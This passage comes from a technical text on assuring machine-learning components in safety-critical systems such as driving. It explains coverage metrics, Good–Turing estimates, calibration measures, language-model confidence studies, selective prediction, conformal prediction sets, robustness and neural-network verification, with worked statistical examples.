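Pairs of condition values are a popular measure of coverage because their number stays manageable. Ten conditions with four values each have 1,048,576 full combinations but only 720 pairs, and every image contains 45 of those pairs. However, a data set can cover every pair and still lack a combination of three conditions, such as a wet road at night with oncoming headlights.

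Coverage of this kind records whether a combination occurs, but not how often. In the example, nine well-chosen images can cover all 21 pairs. A detector that gets all nine right has passed at most one test in any full combination of weather, light and road. Where it has passed one, the upper bound on its failure probability, at 95% confidence, is still 95%. Lowering that bound to 1% in all 18 full combinations would take about 300 failure-free tests in each, or about 5,400 in total.

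Measured coverage also depends on how finely developers divide each condition. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that they have to divide continuous quantities such as brightness into a finite number of values. If "night" includes both a floodlit junction and an unlit lane, images of the junction alone will count as covering night. If the list of conditions omits low sun, coverage can reach 100% even if no photograph was taken into the sun. The National Academies committee wants developers to draw up such lists both by analysing the operating domain and by studying how the collected data vary. It identifies tools for turning these lists into data requirements as a research gap.

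Full coverage of everything on the list may be unnecessary if the system will meet only part of it. Lanus and colleagues therefore proposed set difference combinatorial coverage, which compares two sets of data directly. If S is the set of combinations in the training data and T the set of combinations in use,

Set difference coverage = (combinations in T that are not in S) / (combinations in T).

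Despite its name, it measures a shortfall, so 0 is best and 1 is worst. Suppose the six kinds of scene above are the training data, and the car will drive in cities on clear days, rainy nights and snowy nights, and on motorways on clear nights. These four kinds of scene contain 11 distinct pairs. Three of them (snow at night, snow in a city and a motorway at night) are missing from the training data, so the result is 3/11, or 27%. The missing rural pairs no longer count because the car will not drive on rural roads.

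According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Lanus and colleagues found that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model, and Kuhn and colleagues have used the same kind of combinations to explain what models do. The better model is to be expected from more varied data, but a developer can't tell from it how much coverage is enough. The 27% isn't an error rate, and it gives snow at night the same weight whether the car drives in it every evening or once in ten years.

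Other researchers let an algorithm choose the conditions. Kim and colleagues describe a method in which a network compresses each image into a few numbers, and the tester counts the combinations of those numbers that occur. The method's results correlate strongly with the number of faults found. But the numbers don't correspond to named conditions, so a developer who learns that a combination is missing still doesn't know what to photograph.

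### Estimating how often something new will turn up

No list of conditions is complete, but the data contain some evidence about what is still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the kinds of situation that have occurred exactly once:

Probability that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N,

where N is the number of encounters so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. If 40 kinds occurred once in 10,000 encounters, the probability is about 0.4%.

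This works because any one of the 10,000 encounters could have come last. It would then have been new if its kind occurs nowhere among the other 9,999. That is true of 40 encounters, so 0.4% would have been new. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of N₁/N is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, and the expected probability of meeting a new kind next is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The two are almost equal, and the estimate is slightly too high on average.

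A common approximation for the estimate's standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂)/N, where N₂ is the number of kinds that occurred twice. If 20 kinds occurred twice, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

For a safety engineer, 0.4% is a large number. If the detector failed in every new kind of situation, these failures alone would add 4 × 10⁻³ to the failure probability per encounter, which is 40 times the 10⁻⁴ failure probability that 30,000 failure-free encounters are supposed to support. The detector will probably handle many of the new situations, but a test that contained none of them can't show how many. The estimate also doesn't identify which encounters are new, so a runtime monitor has to do that.

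The estimate requires encounters to be independent and drawn from the profile that will apply in use, and driving data often violate both conditions. If a car passes three pedestrians during its only hailstorm, hail is recorded in three encounters and no longer counts towards N₁, although the car has met it on only one trip. Counting trips instead of encounters corrects this. If 60 kinds occurred on exactly one of 500 trips, the expected number of new kinds on the next trip is 60/500, or about one every eight trips. The second condition fails if the fleet moves to a city with trams, where it will meet new kinds much more often than an estimate from its old records would predict.

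The choice of what counts as a kind can also change the estimate completely. If the only kinds are day and night, both will occur thousands of times and the estimate will be zero. If the description includes each pedestrian's clothes, posture and luggage, nearly every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. The useful level of detail is the one at which the model performs about equally well on everything within a kind, but nobody knows that level in advance. Developers should at least fix the classification before looking at the data, because merging a few rare kinds afterwards can easily improve the result.

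### Weighting local failures by use

Coverage counts combinations, and Good–Turing estimates how often new ones appear, but neither measures how well the model performs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) combines frequency and performance in one estimate. This is the same weighted average we used for the taxi, with thousands of small regions instead of day and night.

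1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same right answer.
2. Use operational data to estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input falls in cell i.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and measure the share λᵢ that the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply and add:

Probability of failure = Σ Opᵢλᵢ, summed over all cells.

The method tests the model on many inputs close to each known one, which an ordinary test set doesn't do. Step 1 relies on the observation that pictures with different labels are never very close together in common image collections. A dark shape at dusk that could be a person or a bin bag is an exception, because either label can be right for the same pixels.

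Dong and colleagues first tried the method on three problems in which a model classifies points in a square.

| Problem | Errors on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Example set by Siemens Mobility, 62,500 cells | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data, 62,500 cells | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data, 250,000 cells | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points follow the operational profile, both columns estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. It seems at least as likely that the lower estimates come from how the method scores the many cells that contain no data. Nobody knows the right answer in those cells, so the method treats the model's most common answer there as correct. A model that is wrong throughout an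 empty cell therefore gets a nearly perfect score for it. This explanation fits the fact that the gap between the columns is widest where the data are sparsest. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring rule is a strong assumption if the model does very badly in some regions.

The stated confidence bound is also doubtful. For the Siemens problem, the paper gives an estimate of 0.4891% and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. But it lists a variance of 0.000004, which would put the bound at about 0.88% under its own formula. The printed bound is right only if the listed variance is really a standard deviation. Whichever bound is correct, an engineer should find out why the test set has a 1.8% error rate before relying on the lower number.

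The space of possible images is too large to divide fully into cells. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and dividing the range of each into ten gives 10³⁰⁷² cells. Dong and colleagues instead compress the images to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and test a random sample of the cells around images they already have. This makes the calculation feasible but leaves out regions without data, so if the collection has no night images, the estimate doesn't cover night conditions. The estimated profile is also wrong if developers have deliberately included as many rare objects as common ones, unless they reweight the data.

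The estimates can still help developers compare models. Training on adversarial examples lowered the estimated failure probability for two image collections and for a simulated underwater vehicle. But for a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs, the same training reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The estimates showed that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

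### Performance in each situation

A less ambitious approach is to divide the operational design domain into a few situations that people can name and report the model's performance in each. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) do this for an object detector trained on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. For each situation, they update a Beta(1, 1) prior with the numbers of people the detector found and missed.

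| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

Overall recall hides the result in fog because only 22 of the 24,650 people were in fog. Weighting conditions by how often they occur in use would hardly help. If fog at dawn or dusk made up 5% of all encounters, overall recall would still be about 63%.

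The results suggest that the detector performs worse in fog than Herd and colleagues' assessment implies. They treat fog as a situation in which performance may be adequate and more testing is needed, but the 95% range for recall in fog is about 10% to 44%, far below the result in clear weather. The range should be somewhat wider, since the calculation treats the 22 people as independent and several of them may have been in the same image. Even so, a developer would be unwise to assume that the detector works in fog.

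They also combine the situations into a single estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. The estimate is still 65.3%, because the frequencies come from the same images as the results, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large on their scale. This corresponds to a margin of about 2.8 percentage points instead of about 0.6. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each one occurs.

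Dividing the data more finely soon leaves some situations with too few examples. The images contain only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The raw recall is therefore 0%, and the prior raises the estimate to 33%, but one truck is too few for either number to be reliable. The paper's uncertainty figures imply about 8,700 trucks in all. If no other situation contained exactly one truck, the Good–Turing estimate would give the next truck about a 1 in 8,700 chance of being in a new situation. That chance is low mainly because the situations are defined so coarsely, with thin mist and dense fog counted as the same weather.

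Estimates for each situation also depend on assigning images to the right situation. If the software that labels the weather wrongly assigned 1% of the people seen on clear days to fog, it would add about 42 people to the 22 already there, and the estimated recall in fog would double to 51%. The uncertainty calculated with the paper's formula would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues tested mistakes of this kind and concluded that they mainly make the results for different situations more alike and don't produce overconfident results. That conclusion seems too optimistic for a situation with so little data, and developers should check the weather labels there as carefully as the labels for pedestrians.

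## Calibration and prediction sets

A recall of 25% in fog describes a group of images, but many trained models also give a probability with each output, such as "pedestrian, 97%". A car could use that probability to decide whether to rely on the output. But the probability comes from the same fitted function as the output, so it can also be wrong, and engineers have to test it separately.

### What a stated probability should mean

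A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Of all the outputs it gives with a probability of 80%, for example, 80% should be right. Write ŷ for the model's answer, y for the right answer and p̂ for the model's confidence, which is the probability it states for its own answer. The model is calibrated if

Pr(ŷ = y, given p̂ = p) = p, for every p.

Few outputs have the same confidence, so testers sort them into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and a point below it indicates overconfidence.

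The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over all bins b.

Suppose a detector has an average confidence of 98% on 70% of its outputs, and 96% of those are right. On another 20% of its outputs, its confidence is 80% and 75% are right. On the last 10%, its confidence is 60% and 55% are right. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.029.

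The Brier score needs no bins. For each output, let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = the average of (p̂ − c)².

The Brier score is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An output with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If a model is right with probability q and always states p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

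### A calibrated model that cannot identify its errors

Suppose two detectors are each right on 98% of images. Detector C assigns 98% confidence to every prediction. Detector D assigns 99.9% confidence on nine tenths of the images and 80.9% on the rest, and its accuracy on each group matches its confidence.

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0164 |
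| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Error rate on the 90% of images with the highest confidence | 2% | 0.1% |

Detectors C and D are both perfectly calibrated, but C's confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, so that confidence can't help identify errors. Detector D has better discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

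The Brier score reflects both properties but differs little between these two detectors, even though a system that relied only on detector D's confident outputs would make a twentieth as many errors per output.

Researchers sometimes attribute the benefits of discrimination to calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are each right 90% of the time and argue that the calibrated one is more useful because its confidence indicates which answers are wrong. But a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, an example they also give, is calibrated even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They call the AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. The AUROC is arguably more useful for a system that has to decide which outputs to trust,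 because developers can correct badly scaled probabilities if the ranking is good, but no rescaling can make detector C's constant output informative.

### Dangerous gaps in a small average

Suppose a model assigns 99.9% confidence to 10% of its outputs, and 99.7% of these are right. The gap is 0.002, so these outputs add only 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 to the ECE. But a system that accepts them will fail on 0.3% of them, three times the 0.1% implied by the model's confidence. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, doesn't help much, since a gap of 0.002 also looks harmless. For safety, testers should compare the stated and observed error rates as a ratio.

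Testers also need a lot of data to distinguish an error rate of 0.3% from the 0.1% implied by 99.9% confidence. In 1,000 outputs with this confidence, a model with an error rate of 0.3% has about a 20% chance of making at most one error, so its confidence could easily look accurate. In 10,000 such outputs, testers would expect 30 errors instead of 10, but collecting those outputs takes 100,000 cases because only a tenth of all outputs have this confidence.

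The choice of bins can raise or lower the ECE. For example, a model might assign 95% confidence to half its outputs and get 85% of them right, and assign 85% confidence to the other half and get 95% of them right. It is then less accurate on the outputs with higher confidence. With one bin from 80% to 100%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each half, the ECE is 0.10.

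Very small bins have the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence on each of ten outputs, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy will average about 0.07 by chance alone. With 1,000 outputs in the bin, the average gap falls to about 0.008. A small test set divided into many bins can therefore make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated.

Equal-width bins are a particularly poor choice for safety. With 15 bins, the top one runs from 93.3% to 100%, so it averages outputs with 94% confidence together with outputs with 99.99% confidence, although the latter implies an error rate 600 times lower. Testers can instead put equal numbers of outputs in each bin, or use narrow bins around the confidence at which the system will act.

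### Overconfident image models

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were well calibrated, at least on yes/no problems. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for a much older design with five layers. Calibration tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

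Their explanation is that after the network classifies almost every training image correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while overfitting made the probabilities worse.

Temperature scaling was the simplest of the remedies tested, and it worked best on images. It reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013. A network computes a score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before the conversion, and developers choose T to fit a separate set of labelled data. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that networks are commonly overconfident, so T usually comes out above 1, which lowers their confidence. With T = 2, a yes/no detector's 99% confidence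 becomes 91%, and its 60% becomes 55%.

Temperature scaling never changes which label has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. In a yes/no detector, it also keeps the ranking of outputs by confidence the same, so discrimination doesn't change either.

The correction also applies only to data like those used to choose T. Suppose a detector always assigns 95% confidence and is right on 97% of daytime images and 85% of night images. If a sixth of the images are taken at night, it is right on 95% overall and perfectly calibrated. In a taxi that does half its driving at night, it is right on only 91%.

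In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured this effect by applying 16 types of distortion, including blur and noise, to images at five intensities. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the distortions.

| Distorted images | Original network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
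| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method, so a low ECE on ordinary test data is weak evidence about calibration in fog. On ad-click data, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

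### Language models' confidence

Developers of language models rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports for nine families of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scale AI publishes calibration errors on its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, but ranks the models by accuracy.

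ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer from memory, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% every time.

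A Brier score can't establish the study's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-calibrated model. A model that was always right and always stated 70% confidence would have an ECE of 0.3 but a Brier score of 0.09, better than any model tested. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so much of its low Brier score must come from accuracy and discrimination.

Models can do much worse on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They removed unsuitable entries, leaving 87.

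| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Solving nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351. Ovadia and colleagues explain that the Brier score has three parts: the score of a constant forecast equal to the average success rate, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating successes from failures. For the bins above, this is roughly 0.093 + 0.267 − 0.010. Miscalibration accounts for most of the score, and the credit for separating successes from failures is very small.

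Khaitan and colleagues are more positive about discrimination because the AUROC was 0.714. But with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.52 to 0.91. The true range is probably wider because the successes were not all independent, as one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three.

The selection of problems also explains some of the overconfidence. If a model's estimates err in both directions, the problems with high estimates will mostly be those it has overestimated. A system that acts only on its most confident outputs makes the same kind of selection.

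Training also seems to affect calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Using reinforcement learning to train models to follow instructions broke this calibration, as did having them reason step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a base model is calibrated when it can predict how likely each answer is before it starts writing, which is difficult if the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

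Distribution shift affects language models too. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.14 for the models' own text probabilities when the calibration and test questions are in different groups of languages, and 0.08 for its proposed correction. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, improved calibration on some unfamiliar kinds of question, though some miscalibration remained.

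### Acting only when confidence is high

The National Academies committee suggests that a system could use a trained model only when the model's reported uncertainty is below a threshold, in which case the component "can guarantee a sufficiently lower error". Researchers call this selective prediction. For a confidence threshold τ, two quantities describe it:

- Share of cases accepted: a(τ) = Pr(p̂ ≥ τ)
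- Error rate among accepted cases: r(τ) = Pr(ŷ ≠ y, given p̂ ≥ τ)

If the model discriminates well, raising τ lowers both. A detector might give the following results.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 1.86% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.37% |
| 99% | 85% | 0.07% |
| 99.9% | 60% | 0.01% |

The error rate in the last row looks low enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁴, but developers have to demonstrate it by testing. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 30,000 independent accepted cases without an error. Because the detector accepts 60% of cases, they have to test 50,000 cases to get that many. If it accepted only 10%, they would have to test 300,000. This detector would probably fail the test, since its true error rate is exactly 10⁻⁴ and it would likely make at least one error in 30,000 accepted cases.

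Developers must also fix the threshold before the test. If they set it afterward, just above the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer, the accepted test cases will contain no errors, however bad the model is.

The system also has to do something about the cases it rejects. If a fallback, such as slowing down and relying on radar, fails on a share f of those, then

Probability of failure = a × r + (1 − a) × f.

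With a = 0.6, r = 10⁻⁴ and f = 1%, the overall error rate is 0.4%, forty times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the fallback. Developers have to measure f on the rejected cases, which are likely to be harder than average. For example, if darkness is the main reason the model rejects images, the fallback will often have to operate in the dark.

Raising the confidence threshold cannot remove some errors. An image of a parked van looks the same whether or not a child is standing behind it. If a child is there in one of every 1,000 such images, a perfectly calibrated model assigns 99.9% probability to "no pedestrian" in all of them, so raising the threshold cannot lower the error rate among them.

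Confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in DNA from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the outputs with a confidence of at least 90% were right. A confidence threshold is a reasonable way to use a model that discriminates well, but the committee's word "guarantee" is too strong. The committee can claim only the reduction in error rate that a test of accepted cases has shown, and only for the operational profile of that test.

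### Building a prediction set

A system can return several possible answers for a doubtful case instead of rejecting it. A prediction set is a set of answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability, and set coverage is how often such sets actually contain it. The National Academies report reproduces an example with three photographs of fox squirrels, in which the 99% prediction set for each photograph contains "fox squirrel".

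Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, builds such sets from any trained model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for 99% coverage.

1. Train the model, then take 999 labelled cases that played no part in the training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the model gave the truth a low probability.
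3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and call the 990th one q.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is at most q.

If q is 0.97, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 3%. For the dark shape on the road at dusk, the model might assign 55% to "person", 43% to "bin bag" and 2% to "dog", so the set contains "person" and "bin bag".

The 99% follows from ranking the score of the new case's true label together with the 999 calibration scores, from lowest to highest. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The set contains the true label if that score is at most q, which happens when it takes one of the first 990 places. The probability is therefore 990/1,000, or 99%, and ties can only raise it. In general, for n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate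 α, q is the calibration score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A poor model's prediction sets have the same coverage but are larger, and a useless model would have to return nearly every label nearly every time.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Independent cases from the same operational profile are exchangeable. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable too, although they aren't independent. Developers often make mistakes with video frames. If they mix all the frames from 50 drives and split them at random, the calibration and test frames are exchangeable, and the prediction sets will achieve their intended coverage in the test. But frames from a 51st drive aren't exchangeable with those frames, so developers should treat each whole drive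 as one case.

Prediction sets are also harder to define for some outputs than others. A self-driving car has to predict the future paths of everyone around it, and the National Academies committee found no general method of representing or calibrating uncertainty about predictions that complex.

### How much calibration data a small error rate needs

The rank of q among the scores can't exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. That is 99 cases for α = 0.01 (99% set coverage), 9,999 for α = 10⁻⁴, and almost a billion for α = 10⁻⁹. With fewer cases, only the set of all labels satisfies the guarantee. At the minimum n, q is the highest score, so a single mislabelled image can push q close to 1 and make the sets useless.

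The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, so true coverage can fall below the target for the one set they have, even if it contains 9,999 cases. With 999 cases and a 99% target, one calibration set in 20 gives a true coverage below about 98.4%. With 9,999 cases and a target miss rate of 10⁻⁴, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds the target is (1 − 10⁻⁴)⁹⁹⁹⁹, or 37%. Developers need about 30,000 cases to reduce that probability to 5%, which follows from the rule of three, and conformal prediction does not lower this requirement.

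### What an average guarantee allows

Set coverage of 99% is also an average over inputs. If 5% of cases are at night, and the sets contain the truth in 100% of daytime cases and 80% of night cases, set coverage is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 80% = 99%. The guarantee holds even though the sets miss the truth in one night case out of five. For the taxi that drives half its hours at night, set coverage would be 90%.

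The average also includes both large and small sets, which matters for a yes/no detector. Its set is usually "pedestrian", "no pedestrian" or both. A set with both always contains the right answer but gives the car no information. If 90% of the sets contain both, the permitted 1% of misses can all fall in the other 10%. The detector would then be wrong in a tenth of the cases where it gave a definite answer, and the guarantee would still hold.

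Developers can fix part of this by calibrating on pedestrians alone. With 999 calibration cases that all contain a pedestrian, the same steps ensure that the set includes "pedestrian" for at least 99% of pedestrians, which gives safety engineers a 1% limit on the miss rate. Developers can also calibrate separately for day and night, but each group then needs its own data. To limit the miss rate to 10⁻⁴ in each of the 18 combinations of weather, light and road in the earlier example, they would need at least 18 × 9,999, or about 180,000, cases.

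Ideally, the sets would have 99% coverage at every input. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved in the early 2010s that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions when inputs vary so much that the same one is unlikely to recur, as with images.

For any image x and any label, such as "bicycle", we can imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that the right label for images extremely similar to x is always "bicycle". If those images make up less than a billionth of the total, 999 calibration cases will almost never include one, so the method receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same set for x. For the method's guarantee to hold in the second world, that set must contain "bicycle" at least 99% of the time. The same argument applies to every label, so the set for x must contain each possible label about 99% of the time.

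Developers can avoid this result by assuming that the second world doesn't exist, for example because very similar images always have the same label. That may well be true of most images, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption as well as on the data.

### Prediction sets under distribution shift

Fog, a new city or a different season breaks exchangeability, and the 99% no longer follows. Several methods replace exchangeability with a different assumption.

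Calibrating separately for daytime and nighttime inputs protects against a change in the mix of the two. This depends on the system being able to identify which group an input belongs to, and on conditions within each group staying the same.

A reweighting method that Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019 gives each calibration case a weight equal to the frequency of such inputs in use divided by their frequency in the calibration data. If night cases rise from 5% to 50%, each night case gets a weight of 10 and each daytime case about 0.53. The method assumes that developers know the new frequencies and that the right label for a given input hasn't changed. In this example, the 999 weighted cases provide only about as much information as 190 unweighted ones. The method also cannot help with snow if the calibration data contain no snow cases.

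**Continuous correction.** Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 to adjust the permitted miss rate after every output:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. A miss makes the next sets larger, and a run of successes slowly makes them smaller. Whatever happens to the inputs, the share of misses approaches α in the long run. The method assumes that the system soon learns the right answer. That is realistic for predicted paths, because, as the National Academies committee notes, a car can see where the other road users went a few seconds later.

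With γ = 0.005 and a target of 1%, the share of misses after T outputs is guaranteed to be within about 199/T of the target, so it takes roughly 200,000 outputs to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 percentage points. The method also corrects for a miss only after it happens. A system could meet the 1% target by returning every label 99 times out of 100 and an empty set the other time.

Suppose developers assume that distribution shift changes the probability of any event by at most ε. The coverage of prediction sets can then fall by at most ε, so sets with 99% coverage would still have at least 98% if ε is 1%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁴, ε must be below 10⁻⁴. Showing that ε is this small would take a lot of data from the new conditions, and developers could use that data to recalibrate instead.

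## Robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Developers can recalibrate a model for fog only if they expect fog and have data from it. To handle conditions they did not prepare for, a system needs either a model that still works or a way to detect that the model may not work.

Robustness is how well a model performs when its inputs change in a stated way. The change has to be stated because a pedestrian detector can cope well with darker images and badly with blurred ones. (For a language model, the change might be a reworded prompt.)

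### Three measures of robustness

The simplest measure is accuracy under natural corruptions. Testers add blur, noise or artificial fog to test images at several strengths and count the errors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did this with a small network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's landing approach. They counted an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or located it too imprecisely. On unaltered images its error rate was 20.2%.

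| Corruption | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

These 15 error rates average 41%, which doesn't represent the network's error rate on either fog or noise. The strengths of the fog and noise also have no common unit, so the table can't establish that the network is more robust to fog than to noise in general.

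Worst-case accuracy is stricter. It is the share of test inputs on which the model gives the right answer after every possible change within a radius ε. In the most common version, each pixel value may change by at most ε, so an image x with the right answer y counts only if

f(x′) = y for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

Nobody can try every x′, so testers usually run an attack algorithm instead. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

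A formally proved radius is the largest ε for which a verification tool can prove that no change of size up to ε alters the model's answer, so it is a lower bound on the smallest change that does. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 images, an attack at a given ε fools it on 300 of those, and a tool proves 480 of the remaining 650 safe. The worst-case accuracy at that ε is then between 48% and 65%, because the other 170 images are undecided.

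### How large a network can be verified

Verification tools calculate limits on each number inside the network, layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons both output x, and the network's final score is the first neuron minus the second plus 0.15. The score is always 0.15, and any positive score counts as correct. But a tool that uses only the limits on each neuron, 0.4 and 0.6, calculates a score between −0.05 and 0.35, so it can't prove that the score is always positive. If it splits the range at 0.5 and treats each half separately, both halves give a score between 0.05 and 0.25, which proves that the score is positive for the whole range.

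Better tools also track how each neuron depends on the input, so they need fewer splits. Large networks still require many splits, and the National Academies committee points out that the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of splitting.

An annual competition has compared these tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the round held in Lisbon in 2026, which again compared tools on speed and on the size of problem they can handle. The results below are from the previous round, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and are for its overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

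| Network | Parameters | Properties decided | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (45 networks) | 13,000 each | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | about 70,000 | 125 of 200 | 125 | 0 |
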